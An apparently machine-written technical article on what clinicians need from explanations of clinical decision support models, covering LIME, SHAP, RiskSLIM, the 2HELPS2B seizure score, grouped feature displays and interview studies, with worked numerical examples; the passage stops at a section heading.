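# Requirements for Explanations in Clinical Decision Support: Simplicity, Natural Representation, Match to Expert Intuition and Stability

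## What clinical decision support explanations are and what is asked of them

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation for a particular patient. It uses data the hospital already records, such as age, blood tests, heart rate trends or the text of an admission note. Its output might be the probability of a cardiac arrest in the next few minutes, a ranking of waiting patients by urgency, or a proposed antibiotic. Many systems add an explanation of why the patient got that output, which the clinician reads while deciding whether to act.

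An explanation in clinical decision support is often expected to be simple, to use terms and displays clinicians already work with, to fit what experts know, and to stay much the same when a measurement shifts slightly. A more basic requirement is fidelity, which means that the explanation must describe what the software actually computed.

### What the systems compute

In the oldest systems, people wrote the rules by hand. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and choose drugs for them, had hundreds of rules drawn from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes the rule that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certain) that it is *Neisseria*. A points score is even simpler. An early warning score, for instance, gives each vital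 sign points for how far it is from normal, adds them up, and prompts a call to a doctor if the total is above a set level.

Developers build a machine-learned model from records of past patients and their outcomes rather than by writing its rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs track those outcomes. Each input to the model is called a feature. Language models are even less like hand-written rules. They take in free text, such as a clinical note followed by a question, and return free text, so the advice and its explanation can arrive in the same paragraph.

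A points score needs no separate explanation, because adding up the points is the whole computation. Models like this are directly interpretable, meaning that their own structure serves as the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) puts decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression in this class. However, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023) point out in *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* that even these models become hard to read when they have more features than a person can keep track of, as they often do in healthcare.

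Neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees are black-box models, meaning a person cannot follow the computation from input to output. For these models, developers add a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after training. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) observes that most such methods replace the question of why the model gave this output with the narrower question of how much each feature contributed. The result is a feature attribution, which assigns one number to each feature. LIME and SHAP are two popular ways to compute these numbers.

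### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one patient. The method makes many altered copies of the patient, each with some features switched off, and runs the black box on every copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient. In symbols, the explanation is

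$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, $z$ is an altered copy of the patient $x$, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which features that copy kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like the patient. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of the explanation; in Ribeiro and colleagues' text examples, it is a cap on the number of words. The formula therefore already includes two of the demands on explanations, because the method trades infidelity, measured by $\mathcal{L}$, against lack of simplicity, measured by $\Omega$. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

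SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output at the moment it appears. That credit depends on which features came earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order:

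$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a set of features that could be added before feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output given the features in $S$. Common versions compute that average as if all features were independent, but some, such as heart rate and blood pressure, are not.

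This formula is attractive because, as Lundberg and Lee show, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they and the baseline sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and if a feature's contribution grows in every circumstance, its attribution never decreases.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a model uses two features, A and B. It predicts a risk of 2% with neither present, 10% with A alone, 6% with B alone, and 30% with both. The patient has both, so there are 28 percentage points above the 2% baseline to explain.

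If A is revealed first, it gets 8 points (from 2 to 10) and B gets the remaining 20 (from 10 to 30). If B is revealed first, it gets 4 points and A gets 24. Each Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is ½(8 + 24) = 16 points for A and ½(4 + 20) = 12 for B. These sum to 28, the total rise from 2 to 30.

A more obvious method is to start from the full patient and remove one feature at a time. Removing A lowers the risk from 30% to 6%, so A gets 24 points. Removing B lowers it from 30% to 10%, so B gets 20. These sum to 44, which is 16 more than the total rise in risk. The extra 16 points come from the interaction between the features, which raises the risk only when A and B occur together. Removal credits the whole interaction to both features, so it is counted twice, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

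LIME can land on either answer, or in between, depending on how fast its weights fall off:

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Linear fit, all four combinations weighted equally | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Linear fit, weight halves with each feature removed | 18.7 | 14.7 | 33.3 |
| Linear fit, nearly all weight close to the patient | about 24 | about 20 | about 44 |
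| Removing one feature at a time | 24 | 20 | 44 |

(The equal-weight fit matches the Shapley values here but puts this patient's risk at 26%, where the model's output is 30%. Lundberg and Lee derive the weights that avoid this: they force the fit to be exact for the full patient and for the empty one.)

All of these numbers are calculated correctly from the same model, but they measure different things. A clinician who wants to know how much the model's output would change if A went away needs the 24, and a chart with a 16-point bar beside A would mislead them. The interaction also can't be recovered from the Shapley values alone, because a model in which A always adds 16 points and B always adds 12 would produce the same chart.

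### The four requirements, and fidelity

An explanation is simpler when the reader has to keep less in mind to use it. The usual measure is a count. *Explainability in action*, an assessment of explanation methods on health data, counts the conditions in a rule, so "Age > 45 AND BMI > 30" has length 2.

Natural representation means expressing the explanation in the units, concepts and displays clinicians already use. One intensive care doctor in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) wanted the system to flag the organ systems holding a patient back, such as "brain and cardiovascular". A scoping review, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reports that health professionals liked grouped features and whole-number percentages, and found decimals and negative values confusing. Raw SHAP output is a list of signed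 decimals, so it fails this requirement whether or not it is correct.

Match to expert intuition, or plausibility, is how well an explanation fits what an expert believes, whether or not it describes the model. Lundberg and Lee told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 when the patient has both and 0 when the patient has neither, then asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2. The answers agreed with SHAP (one point each) much better than with rival methods. These people knew the model, whereas a clinician using a black box can only compare the explanation with beliefs about the disease. Not all clinicians want explanations that just repeat what they already believe. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth", while another doctor said that a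 plausible explanation would make them rethink.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the inputs change slightly and the prediction stays nearly the same. Small input changes are routine in a hospital, as when a nurse repeats a blood pressure reading, a laboratory reruns a test, or software fills in a missing value. The definition requires a similar prediction because the explanation should change if the predicted risk jumps. Researchers measure stability by adding a little noise to the inputs and comparing the explanations before and after.

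Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. The other four requirements mean little without it. For example, suppose software prints "age, blood pressure, lactate" beside every prediction. This explanation is short, readable by any clinician, sensible to most of them, and unaffected by measurement error, so it meets all four requirements, yet it carries no information about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a meaningful explanation must have at least local fidelity, which means it corresponds to how the model behaves on inputs close to the patient's data.

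*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that physicians who were shown a set of simple rules approximating a ventilation support tool's model unanimously asked the designers to remove the rules. The physicians worried that less experienced users would learn incorrect or unvalidated rules from the display, and two of them wrote of "false security".

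### From MYCIN to the Toronto interviews

Hospitals debated explanations, in some form, long before machine learning. When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the user could type WHY to see the rule behind it. The user could also type HOW about an established fact to see the rule that had produced it, or a reminder that the user had entered it. An explanation that prints the rule the program ran is almost perfectly faithful to how the program works.

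Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, and rated never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45. More than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, but the ratings did not differ much between subgroups. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive" and that it "seem reasonable" as it works. These are early versions of natural representation and match to expert intuition. The call for persuasive explanations is slightly worrying, because a system that is sometimes wrong could persuade physicians to accept bad advice.

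Printing MYCIN's rules as explanations satisfied people less than its builders had hoped. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students from the rules and found that the reasons behind them were missing. For example, one rule withholds tetracycline from children under 8 but does not mention that the drug deposits in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program also could not justify the order in which it tried its rules, which was only the order in which people had entered them. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, made the more general point that a trace shows what a program did but not why it was reasonable, because programmers use that knowledge to write the program but do not include it in the code. So fidelity is necessary but clearly not enough. Clancey also observed that physicians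 often could not justify rules that they themselves believed and followed, which complicates any appeal to expert reasoning.

The question came up again with machine-learned models, and it was harder to answer because there was no longer a rule to print. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They described to intensive care staff an imaginary tool that warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and to emergency staff one that gave a high risk score to a patient who looked well. They drew three metrics for judging explanations from the clinicians' answers.

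A domain-appropriate representation suits the clinical task and leaves out what staff on that ward already know. Potential actionability means that the explanation informs what the clinician does next, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or intervening. Consistency means that explanations should change visibly when the prediction changes, and should vary only for clinically relevant reasons rather than because of incidental design choices.

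These metrics partly overlap with the four requirements. Natural representation is close to the first metric. Simplicity is not a separate metric but appears under actionability, in a remark that explanations should be "parsimonious and timely". Stability is related to the second half of consistency. The first half rules out explanations that never change, which none of the four requirements does. Every clinician interviewed spoke of alignment with expectations and clinical presentation, but fit with expert knowledge did not become a metric.

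Later and related lists of requirements also differ. Jia and colleagues derive a different set of four from research on how experts decide and communicate. Stodt, Reich and Knahl, in *Demystifying XAI*, collect nine from a literature review. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose five principles for explanations in general. The four requirements used here are therefore drawn from demands that recur across this literature rather than from a single author.

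| | Tonekaboni and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Stodt and colleagues | Alvarez-Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Under actionability | Salient, timely information | No excessive detail | Parsimony |
| Natural representation | Domain-appropriate representation | Levels of abstraction | Visual aids | Easily understood quantities |
| Match to expert intuition | In interviews only | In the rationale only | Domain knowledge | Not listed |
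| Stability | Related to consistency | Not listed | Not listed | Tested, but not a principle |
| Fidelity | Not a separate metric | In the rationale only | Accuracy and truthfulness | Not listed |

Stability is the requirement most often missing from these lists. This may be because the lists rely on interviews and on studies of how people explain things to each other, and someone who sees an explanation once cannot tell that repeating a blood test would have changed it.

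The Toronto evidence is limited, as is usual for a pilot study. It comes from ten people at one children's hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning, and they were responding to hypothetical tools. It shows what some clinicians expect to find useful, and it reveals a conflict that the four requirements leave out. Tonekaboni and colleagues advise against highlighting a patient's age, even when age is an important feature, if the clinician would do the same thing at any age. Omitting it makes the explanation shorter and more useful on the ward, but also hides a feature that actually influenced the model's output.

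## Simplicity: how much an explanation should contain

Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest leaving out a patient's age, which makes an explanation one feature shorter. This may or may not help the reader, because length is only part of what makes explanations hard to use.

### What to count

Researchers can measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its features, the conditions in its rules, or the new concepts a reader has to learn to understand it. They can also time people as they use it. Time also depends on the reader and the task, so it is most useful for finding out which of the counts are worth reducing.

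Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* with 900 people recruited online. They kept 367 in the analysis, and most of the others had failed the practice questions. The explanations were lists of if-then rules about which medicines, or in a parallel version which meals, suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or judge whether changing one observation would change the answer. The table gives the extra seconds people took to answer correctly.

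| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Defining new concepts separately by name, instead of writing them out inside the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The two length effects were statistically significant in only one of the two versions, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It was the meals version according to the text and the medicines version according to the table of p-values.

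The last row is surprising. Giving a cluster of conditions its own name makes each rule shorter, yet people were slower, perhaps because they had to look up the definition. But these concepts were invented, and a clinician who already knows what "shock" means wouldn't need to look it up, so grouping features under a familiar clinical name may well save time.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this led participants to take longer when they had difficulty. A doctor who can't take extra time might make mistakes instead, but the experiment doesn't show that. The task also affected response time more than the explanation's length did. Going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds, whereas participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say what would happen if one observation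 changed than to make a prediction.

### Simpler models and better decisions

People can use an explanation quickly and still decide badly with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this difference with 3,800 lay people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its coefficients (for example, $350,000 per bathroom) or the model was a black box.

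People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the error less than people who couldn't, and a second experiment with prices scaled down to the national level gave the same result. The number of features seemed to make little difference. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between those who could see the coefficients and those who couldn't disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a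 red message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the coefficients again made people correct the error less if they didn't get the message, but had no significant effect if they did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, with people too busy reading coefficients to notice the third bathroom. Consistent with this, the visible eight-feature model, which showed the most information, gave the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. A doctor would probably spot an absurd potassium reading more readily than a lay person spots an extra bathroom, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people will catch a model's errors because they can predict its output.

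### Building simplicity into the model

One way to get a short explanation is to build a short model, such as the points scores doctors have used for decades. Experts chose the items and points for some of these scores by hand. Developers who start from patient data usually fit a logistic regression and then round its coefficients to whole numbers. Rounding can badly damage the model because any coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. In one test in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), rounding removed every feature, so the model gave everyone the same risk.

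Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, avoids the rounding step by searching directly among whole-number scores. It solves

$$\min_{\lambda\in\mathcal L}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i\langle\lambda,x_i\rangle}\bigr)+C_0\,\|\lambda\|_0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the list of points, $x_i$ holds the features of past patient $i$, and $\langle\lambda,x_i\rangle$ is that patient's total score, including a constant. The label $y_i$ is $+1$ if the patient had the outcome and $-1$ if not. The first term is large when scores strongly favor the wrong outcome. The second term is $C_0$ times the number of features with nonzero points, so an extra feature is included only if it reduces the first term by more than $C_0$. The set $\mathcal L$ contains the allowed points, such as whole numbers from −5 to 5, and developers can add limits such as "at most five features". A total score $s$ corresponds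 to a risk of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

The formula has the same form as LIME's, but the error is different. LIME measures how far an explanation departs from the black box it describes. RiskSLIM's score is itself the predictive model, so its error is measured against what happened to real patients.

The search is hard because whole-number points can't be adjusted gradually. RiskSLIM splits the possible scores into regions, calculates a bound on how good any score in each region could be, and discards regions that can't beat the best score so far. If no regions are left, that score is provably the best one on the training data. If time runs out first, the gap between that score and the best remaining bound shows how much improvement is still possible. If a developer's five-item score performs badly, a proof that no better one exists means the constraints on the score are too tight.

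Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with six rounding-based methods on six datasets, allowing at most five features. RiskSLIM had the best or joint-best calibration (how closely predicted risks match observed ones) on five of the six. Only one dataset was medical, with 961 mammography cases. There, RiskSLIM's average calibration error was 5.0%, against 8.5% to 16.2% for the three customary ways of rounding. All four methods were about equally good at ranking patients with cancer above those without it. So rounding did little harm to the ranking on this dataset, but it did spoil the percentages that a clinician would read off beside the score. (How short scores compare with black boxes in accuracy is a separate question, which comes up later.)

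*Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a web interface to RiskSLIM for medical professionals who don't specialise in machine learning.

### Scoring one patient with 2HELPS2B

Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on 2HELPS2B, a RiskSLIM score for seizures in intensive care. Seizures in critically ill patients often cause no convulsions, so staff can find them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording needs equipment and trained staff, so the hospital uses the score, calculated from the first hour of recording, to decide how long to record each patient.

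An imaginary patient stays confused after severe pneumonia and has never had a seizure. The first hour of EEG shows sharp discharges repeating once a second over the left side of the brain, with no other activity on top of them. It also shows a few isolated sharp waves. The items and points come from *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

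| Item | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief runs of fast rhythmic activity that may be part of a seizure | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 1 |
| A repeating or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a one-sided or independent two-sided pattern | 1 | 0 |
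| Any earlier seizure | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 2 |

A total of 2 or more means a seizure risk above 25% and a recommendation of at least 24 hours of recording. A total of 1 means a risk of about 12% and a recommendation of 12 hours, and a total of 0 means a risk below 5%, for which one hour is enough. The clinician can therefore see without software that the isolated sharp waves doubled this patient's recording time. The clinician can also see that if a relative now mentions a seizure last year, the total rises to 3 and the plan stays the same.

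The arithmetic is simple, but someone who doesn't read EEGs would have to learn half a dozen new concepts to understand the terms. This kind of complexity slowed Lage and colleagues' participants most.

Hsiao and colleagues applied the score to 670 routine EEGs from a hospital in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1 (26 of 218) and all five that scored 4 or more. The 12% matches the risk the score assigns to a total of 1, which is encouraging for such short recordings, but five is a very small group. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* has since examined whether the score also predicts recovery and death.

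### Cutting a long list

A black box may use dozens of features, and the usual way to shorten its explanation is to show only the largest contributions. Suppose a model has ten features, which contribute 8, 6, 5, −4, −4, 3, 3, 2, −2 and −1 percentage points to one patient's risk. Together they put the patient's risk 16 points above the baseline.

The contributions total 38 points in absolute value, and the top three account for 19, or half. But all three raise the risk, and their sum exceeds the net effect. The clinician sees only features that raise the patient's risk, not the two that lower it by 4 points each, which together cancel out the largest bar.

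| Features shown | Share of the absolute total | Sum of the bars shown | Risk-lowering features shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 19 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 71% | 11 | 2 of 4 |
| 7 | 87% | 17 | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 16 | 4 of 4 |

Showing more bars doesn't always bring their total closer to the true sum. The five-bar chart is further off than the three-bar chart. A simple fix is to add a bar for everything left out. A single bar of −3 would correct the sum, but it would still hide that large effects are cancelling each other. It is better to add two bars, one of +8 for the other features that raise the risk and one of −11 for those that lower it.

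A three-item points score can look exactly like a three-bar chart, but features missing from the score had no effect on the result, whereas features missing from the chart may have. A score with too few items predicts less well, and the developer can measure that loss before any patient is involved. When a chart shows too few features, it reflects the model less faithfully, by an amount that varies from patient to patient and that the clinician cannot see.

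### Clinicians who distrusted simple explanations

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, four physicians wanted the approximate rules removed from a ventilation tool. Three agreed that the rules were easy to understand and the fourth gave no answer, but all four rated them unsuitable for clinical work. They thought the display would make the model itself seem just as simple as the rules, and that a note explaining the approximation would only demand more of the reader. Their reasoning holds up, although their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had already helped design the tool and were looking at mock-ups without real patients.

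Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them a toy example with three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of SHAP scores, the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and a set of weighted rules that was itself the model. The clinicians tended to prefer the SHAP scores because they could take them in at a glance. Yet one asked "is it really then that simple?", and another found such scores almost "not believable" for complex decisions. Rules made a prediction more believable, but two of the ten clinicians who discussed them thought a long set would be too complicated to use on the spot. Another interviewee said that people struggle to weigh more than four or five variables at once. This leaves little room to add detail to an explanation that seems too simple before it becomes too long to use.

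Clinicians have good reason to doubt a short chart of a black box, because it leaves out the interactions between features and often most of the features too. The same doubt would be a mistake with 2HELPS2B, which is as simple as it looks. Because a clinician can't tell the two apart from the display alone, the label should say whether the items are the whole calculation or a summary of it.

Röber and colleagues worry that a simple explanation may strengthen a wrong belief when it fits what the reader already expects, and that an experienced clinician may dismiss a simple explanation altogether. Their interviews make both reactions plausible but don't show how often either happens.

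### Layers and detail on demand

One answer to these complaints is to give the short version first, then the details. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-level explanation for a model that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in newly arrived trauma patients. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. As staff enter observations, it updates its estimates of the unmeasured variables.

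The first level lists the most important findings. To choose them, the software removes each finding in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. It lists the findings whose effect exceeds a cut-off, which it lowers until at least half of the findings are on the list. For one patient with an 11% risk, somewhat above the average for trauma patients, the explanation lists four findings that raise the risk, including blood in the chest and a very low level of consciousness. It also lists three that lower it, including a normal lactate. The second level adds intermediate states, such as how well oxygen is reaching the tissues. The third level shows how each finding affected those states.

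Unlike the top-three chart, this first level shows evidence both for and against the prediction. But Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that removing findings one at a time can miss important ones. If either of two findings would be enough to produce the prediction, removing just one doesn't change it, so both can be left off the list.

The researchers tried the explanation on 16 clinicians and 10 real cases. Each clinician saw half of the cases with the prediction alone and half with the explanation as well. The clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, but most found them very wordy. They liked the first level and thought the third too complicated. The explanation did not raise their trust in the prediction (p = 0.82) or change their plans for the patient. For patients who did have coagulopathy, their risk estimates were correctly higher with the explanation, but the difference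 was barely significant (p = 0.048). The researchers had chosen only cases that the model got right, so the trial can't show whether the levels help clinicians notice a mistake.

The main screen of the ventilation interface shows how certain the system is and warns of unusual input values. A button opens a second screen with the available inputs, the seven most important features (or all of them, if the user asks), and the rules that the physicians rejected. For the list of inputs, the physicians chose the most detailed version, with values and times, while four intensive care nurses, one of whom wrote "More is less", chose the least detailed.

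Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, though they did not test this. Some evidence from clinical systems indicates that the default amount of explanation matters. According to Lage and colleagues, Bussone and others found in 2015 that very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent ones prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

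Detail on demand reduces overload fairly well, but it does not fix a misleading summary. The rules in the ventilation tool were already on the second screen, and the physicians still wanted them removed. The nurses said the main screen was the only one they wanted to use, so anything needed for safety has to be there. A warning about unusual inputs is a good candidate, since a similar message removed the harm caused by showing coefficients in the apartment experiments.

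Clinicians also need a reason to ask for the detail. If they see only three bars of 8, 6 and 5 points, nothing looks wrong, so they have no reason to ask. If the main screen also shows totals of +8 and −11 for the remaining features, they can see that the omitted features matter about as much as those shown.

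## Natural representation: explaining in clinical terms

A clinician who asks for the detail behind a prediction may see a line such as "Cr change from min > 0.35". *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) gives this example from a 146-feature model that estimates a child's risk of dying in intensive care. The line means that the latest creatinine result (a blood test of kidney function) is more than 0.35 above the patient's lowest. Intensive care staff know creatinine well, but they don't usually think about it in this form.

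### Why model inputs make poor explanations

Developers choose inputs to suit the model. A monitor may record thousands of heart-rate readings during an operation, but most models need a fixed number of inputs, so software replaces the readings with a few summaries, such as their average, standard deviation and slope. In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a Chinese children's hospital, who found such summaries unfamiliar. A doctor can read a pulse curve at a glance but does not know what counts as a high slope.

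With clinical notes, the problem is that an explanation can highlight text that has little clinical meaning on its own. Language software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an explanation method then scores each token. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the stay was long or short. Among LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens from each of 20 summaries, the most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your".

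After the researchers filtered these out, the list contained sensible words such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral". But the filter also removes "no", so "no fever" becomes "fever". Scoring single tokens also splits up "chronic kidney disease", which is one diagnosis. Scoring whole phrases would help with both problems.

It would not fix the way LIME tests the model. Miok and colleagues made 500 altered copies of an invented note by deleting words at random, as LIME does. The model still gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some with only ten tokens left. LIME fits its explanation to copies like these, so the explanation partly describes how the model reacts to text that no doctor would write. (A language model can write its explanation in fluent sentences instead, which brings problems of its own.)

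A single pixel in an image has no clinical meaning, so the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most. A heat map shows only where the evidence is, which is part of a reason, though it looks natural because radiologists also point at places in images. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* describes a study of seven physicians who saw which areas of a chest X-ray had influenced a COVID-19 severity score. They liked being able to switch the overlay on and off, but couldn't tell how the shadowing in the lungs had affected the score.

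### Tracing a feature back to its readings

VBridge keeps the engineered features but connects each one to the data behind it. Cheng and colleagues built it around models that predict complications after heart surgery, using the records of 1,826 children, a quarter of whom had complications. When the software creates a feature, it stores the path from the original table to the final number. It also calculates a SHAP value for each feature. Clinicians can open the original curve behind a feature and see the influential stretches highlighted.

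To find those stretches, the software slides a window along the readings. At each position it replaces the readings inside the window with a straight line and recalculates the feature. If the feature was $x$ and becomes $x'$, every reading in the window gets $(x-x')/|x|$ added to its influence score. Suppose five pulse readings are 130, 130, 60, 130 and 130, with an average of 116. Replacing the middle three with a line from 130 to 130 raises the average to 130, so the window scores (116 − 130)/116, or −0.12. The dip is what pulled the average down. (The line can't be an ordinary least-squares fit to the readings in the window, although the paper's description sounds like one. Such a fit would leave the average and the overall slope exactly as they were, and the method would find nothing.)

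The highlighting shows which readings affected the feature, while the SHAP value shows how the feature affected the prediction. The two are easy to confuse. In one case study, a cardiologist thought that a sudden drop in an infant's pulse explained a build-up of lactate, and he opened the highlighting to see whether the model had "captured" the drop. The highlights mostly covered a later period, when a heart-lung machine had taken over. He concluded that the model had relied on a slightly different period than he would have, but the highlighting can't show which period the model relied on.

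VBridge also marks values outside a reference range, which it calculates from similar patients who had no complications. Cheng and colleagues describe this range as the 95% confidence interval of the group's average. A range defined this way would be far too narrow, because the interval measures how precisely the average is known and shrinks as the group grows. One case study used a reference group with 550 healthy infants. If their values followed a bell curve, more than 90% of those values would fall outside the interval. In the other case study, most test results counted as normal, so the software probably uses a wider range.

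In that second case, a senior physician first judged a child unlikely to have lung complications, then changed her mind after tracing the model's main features back to the record. This shows that she could follow the explanation, which was VBridge's purpose. The case study doesn't report what happened to the child, so we can't tell whether she was right to change her mind. Both physicians had also helped to design the tool.

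### Grouping features

A simpler remedy is to combine all features from the same measurement. Barda and colleagues tried this in five mock-ups, which they showed to 21 intensive care nurses and physicians in three focus groups. Participants preferred one bar for blood pressure to a separate bar for each of its features. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display, while physicians wanted one they could explore.

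The final design has one bar per group. Hovering over a bar shows the group's individual features in plainer words, such as "Cr has increased since minimum value". Selecting a bar also shows the original readings, with the points the model used marked on the curve.

SHAP values are easy to group because they can be added together, as VBridge does. Cheng and colleagues say that the sum approximates the effect of removing the whole group from the model. The approximation can be poor. In the earlier two-feature example, feature A had a Shapley value of 16 points, but removing it lowered the risk by 24.

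Adding the contributions of related features can also hide large effects that offset each other. Suppose a patient's blood pressure features have only small effects, while average heart rate raises the predicted risk by 6 percentage points, heart rate variability lowers it by 5, and the heart rate trend raises it by 1. The heart rate contributions add up to an increase of only 2 points.

| Contribution to risk (points) | Heart rate | Blood pressure |
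|---|---|---|
| Average | +6 | +1 |
| Variability | −5 | 0 |
| Trend | +1 | +1 |
| Bar for the group | +2 | +2 |
| Total ignoring signs | 12 | 2 |

Both groups get the same bar, "+2", which is a fair summary for blood pressure but hides a large cancellation within heart rate. The prediction depends on that cancellation continuing. If the variability changed so that it no longer lowered the risk, and nothing else changed, the heart-rate bar would rise from +2 to +7.

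If the display sorts groups by bar size, heart rate also ranks below any group with a bar of +3. As with a shortened chart, two bars (here +7 and −5) would show the cancellation without bringing back all the individual features.

There is still a good argument for adding the attributions together. The average, latest and lowest heart rate overlap a great deal, so the way an attribution method divides credit among them is partly arbitrary. Their total depends less on that division.

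### The breast radiotherapy study

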